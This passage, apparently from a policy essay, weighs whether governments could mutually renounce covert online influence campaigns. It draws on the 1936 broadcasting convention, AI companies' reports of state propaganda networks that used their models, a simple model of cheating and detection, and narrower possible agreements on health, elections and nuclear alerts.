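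The plainest rule is in the *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and “Fake News”, Disinformation and Propaganda* (2017), issued by the officials who monitor freedom of expression for the United Nations and for regional bodies covering Europe, the Americas and Africa. Under it, states should not make, sponsor or spread statements they know, or reasonably should know, to be false. The rule applies wherever the audience lives, but it is a recommendation that no court enforces. It also covers only falsehood, so a state could use invented people to post accurate material without breaking it.

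Governments have not strengthened this since. The Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, commits them to teach media literacy and support independent media, but not to stop running covert campaigns of their own.

### The broadcasting treaty of 1936

Governments once tried to write such a promise into a treaty. *The League of Nations and the Mass Media* (Nordenstreng and Seppä, 1986) traces the attempt to the idea of "moral disarmament", which held that countries would not give up weapons while their newspapers taught people to hate each other. In 1931 Poland proposed punishing journalists who published false and tendentious reports. Sweden proposed that, during a crisis, governments suppress propaganda that hindered a peaceful settlement, as far as their laws allowed. A League of Nations committee dropped the Swedish clause because countries' press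 laws differed too much.

Radio was easier to restrain, since governments controlled or licensed the stations. On 23 September 1936, 28 states signed a convention in Geneva, agreeing to stop broadcasts that incited war or stirred up unrest in another member's territory, and broadcasts that harmed international understanding through statements the broadcasters knew or ought to have known were wrong. The rapporteurs arrived at nearly the same standard in 2017. Article 4 of the convention (printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1985) also required stations to verify their news about international relations, especially in a crisis.

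Britain ratified the treaty in 1937 and France in March 1938, and it took effect that April. But it did not bind the governments whose broadcasts most worried the others. The United Nations Treaty Collection's list of members omits Germany, Italy and Japan, as well as the United States and Poland (*International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*). The Soviet Union had signed but not ratified, a minister told the House of Commons in May 1938 (Hansard, *HC Deb 05 May 1938 vol 335 c1059W*). A year after the treaty took effect, Grandin (1939) wrote in *The Political Use of the Radio* that broadcasting often served "to incite hatred throughout the world".

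The Soviet Union finally ratified the treaty in 1983, but it refused compulsory arbitration and kept the right to take "any measures" to protect its interests. Those could include jamming foreign stations, as it was then doing to Radio Liberty. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and East Germany followed in 1984. Over the same few years the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain withdrew, and France explained that its new broadcasting law was incompatible with the treaty. The treaty still exists, and Russia is still a member.

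This record supports the sceptics up to a point. The dictatorships stayed out when the treaty might have restrained them, and the Soviet bloc joined only on terms that left it free to act as it liked. Nordenstreng and Seppä quote a former League official who blamed the spread of dictatorship after 1933 for ending this work. Still, the treaty took effect the year before a world war, so its record is a poor test of whether such agreements can work. It also obliged democracies to police what private stations broadcast. A ban on a government's own fake personas would not restrict private speakers, so democracies would have less reason to leave it.

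Russia and China would probably want more than such a ban. In 2011 they proposed a code of conduct at the United Nations that called on states to curb information that undermines other countries' political and social stability. That could include a truthful, signed article about corruption in Moscow. Democracies could not accept this without giving up the open messaging that Brandt and others recommend.

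### What rivals have done since 2022

OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, including ordinary criminals and influence campaigns from several countries. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports operations linked to China and others that probably came from Russia and Iran. More followed in 2026, which OpenAI described in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and later reports. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) covers the most recent.

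| Linked to | Campaign | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| China | Covert operations by a user connected to Chinese law enforcement | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| China | Two groups of accounts that joined American debates on subjects including AI | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Russia | Promotion of a supposed expert institute based in Israel | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Russia | Scripts for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic, September 2026 |
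| Iran | Plans and personas for three state propaganda bodies | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Iran | Articles by invented journalists, July 2025 to October 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 |

Rivals continued their campaigns after the Pentagon reviewed its own in 2022. But this is weak evidence about whether they would reciprocate restraint, because the Pentagon restored its stricter rules privately and the public learned of them only in June 2024. Even a Russian or Chinese official who had known about the stricter rules would have seen the Pentagon-linked sites buying advertisements from 2023 onwards. OpenAI's reports also can't show whether rivals' campaigns became more or less common after 2022, because the company began publishing them only in 2024.

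France is a slightly better test. In October 2021 it announced that its forces would not use online influence to destabilise foreign states, and its last troops left the Central African Republic in December 2022. Yet Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, who was still using Claude to put anti-French talking points into stories for Radio Lengo Songo, a station the mercenary group Wagner created and funded in 2017. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, which grew out of Wagner's influence work, and Antoniuk reports that OpenAI saw signs of Politology behind the Russian campaign in Latin America.

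Russia kept attacking France after France had publicly limited its own conduct and withdrawn its soldiers. France never renounced fake personas, though, which weakens the example. Russia also had its own reasons to continue, since it was helping to keep a friendly government in power. But the sceptics' point is that rivals have such independent motives. Iran's motives seem independent too. The Iranian operators whom Anthropic caught tied their work to an official doctrine that treats propaganda as a religious and strategic duty, at home as well as abroad.

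An agreement with Moscow, Beijing and Tehran would also miss campaigns run by America's partners. Anthropic traced one such campaign, with about 300 fake accounts, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator drafted testimony for the UN Human Rights Council and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament.

### Why slow discovery undermines a bargain

A promise of mutual restraint works only if each side can find out when the other cheats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of mutual restraint is worth 3 to a government, a year of mutual deception is worth 1, and a year of deceiving a rival who holds back is worth 5. Suppose too that the government values each year at 80 per cent of the year before, and that both sides return to deception for good once the rival discovers the cheating.

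Keeping the bargain is then worth 15 in total. Cheating is worth 14.8 if the rival finds out after three years, and 16.8 if it takes four. The vaccine campaign was exposed after four years, and the military's other fake accounts lasted almost five, so at that speed cheating is worth more than keeping the bargain. Faster detection would help. Anthropic says it sometimes catches an operation while its operators are still putting it together, though it can do this only when they use its models.

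If a government values mutual deception at more than 3, it gains by cheating however quickly the rival finds out. Sceptics in effect believe this about Russia, China and Iran, and Brandt's point that lying does such governments almost no political harm supports their view. But these governments also work hard to keep foreign messages from their own people. China blocks most Western platforms, and the CIA still thought it worth running fake accounts on Chinese ones. A government that fears such messages might make concessions to stop them.

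### Smaller bargains

Rivals have sometimes kept a narrow promise for a while. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. The security firm FireEye counted far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups afterwards, although the decline had begun in 2014 and the United States had been threatening sanctions. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the deal. The United States had given up little, since it said it did not steal for companies anyway, and it remained free to spy for political purposes.

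Health emergencies would suit a similar promise, because epidemics cross borders and breaches are easy to recognise. The promise could apply while a World Health Organization emergency declaration is in force. The declaration for Covid ran from January 2020 to May 2023 and would have covered the whole American campaign. But the United States left the organisation in January 2026 and might not accept its dates. China and the United States also both spread false stories about Covid during the pandemic, when such a promise would have mattered most.

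A promise not to interfere with vote counting would not restrict persuasion. The third Oxford statement, summarised in barnoldlaw's *Interference* (2020), would have states refrain from cyber operations that harm balloting, the verification of votes or the information people need to vote. A false polling date, for example, is easy to disprove. But a government that holds no competitive elections has less to fear from tampering, so it would probably want something in return for such a promise.

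Rivals have the strongest shared interest in restraint where nuclear weapons are involved. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister answered an invented news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. No nuclear power gains from a fake launch order or a forged warning that its enemy might believe. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping already made a related promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A ban on faking nuclear orders and alerts would be the easiest of these bargains to reach, but it would change the least because none of the exposed campaigns faked them.

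Allied democracies could agree, without waiting for rivals, not to covertly target each other's citizens and to share account and payment records when one of them finds a suspicious network. Several of the exposed campaigns targeted people in friendly countries, including the Pentagon's campaign aimed at Filipinos and Stoic's, allegedly run on Israel's behalf, aimed at Americans and Canadians. When Canada raised its concerns with Israel, there was no agreed procedure for getting an answer.

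Allies have resisted this kind of promise before. After Edward Snowden's leaks showed American spying on Germany, Berlin asked Washington for a no-spying agreement, and the talks failed. Secretly persuading an ally's public should be easier to give up than spying, because it yields no intelligence, but the recent trend is discouraging. In 2024 the Biden administration signed agreements with about two dozen countries to counter information manipulation by foreign states. Those agreements covered only other countries' campaigns, and the Trump administration ended them in 2025.

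### Evidence that would change the argument

Rivals must be able to see restraint before anyone can test whether they would return it. A government could, for example, publish a ban on covert messages about health and let inspectors from an allied country check each year that its agencies were complying. Researchers would then count the covert campaigns traced to each rival for several years before and after the announcement, both on health and on a subject the ban left out, such as the war in Ukraine. Companies find more campaigns when they look harder, so a raw total would mislead. Comparing the two subjects would remove much of that problem, just as Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compared districts in Pakistan.

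If campaigns about health fell while those about Ukraine continued, the rival would probably be responding to the ban. If both continued at the same rate for several years despite clean inspections, the sceptics would be right about that rival and that subject. A fall in both would be harder to interpret, because the operators might have moved to models and platforms where nobody could see them. Leaked planning documents might show whether officials had discussed the American ban.

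The argument about norms concerns governments that are neither allies nor rivals, so it needs different evidence. After a democracy renounced covert campaigns, more of them might adopt positions like New Zealand's or condemn Russian operations they had previously ignored. If their positions and UN votes stayed the same, the renunciation would have won the democracy no visible support abroad.
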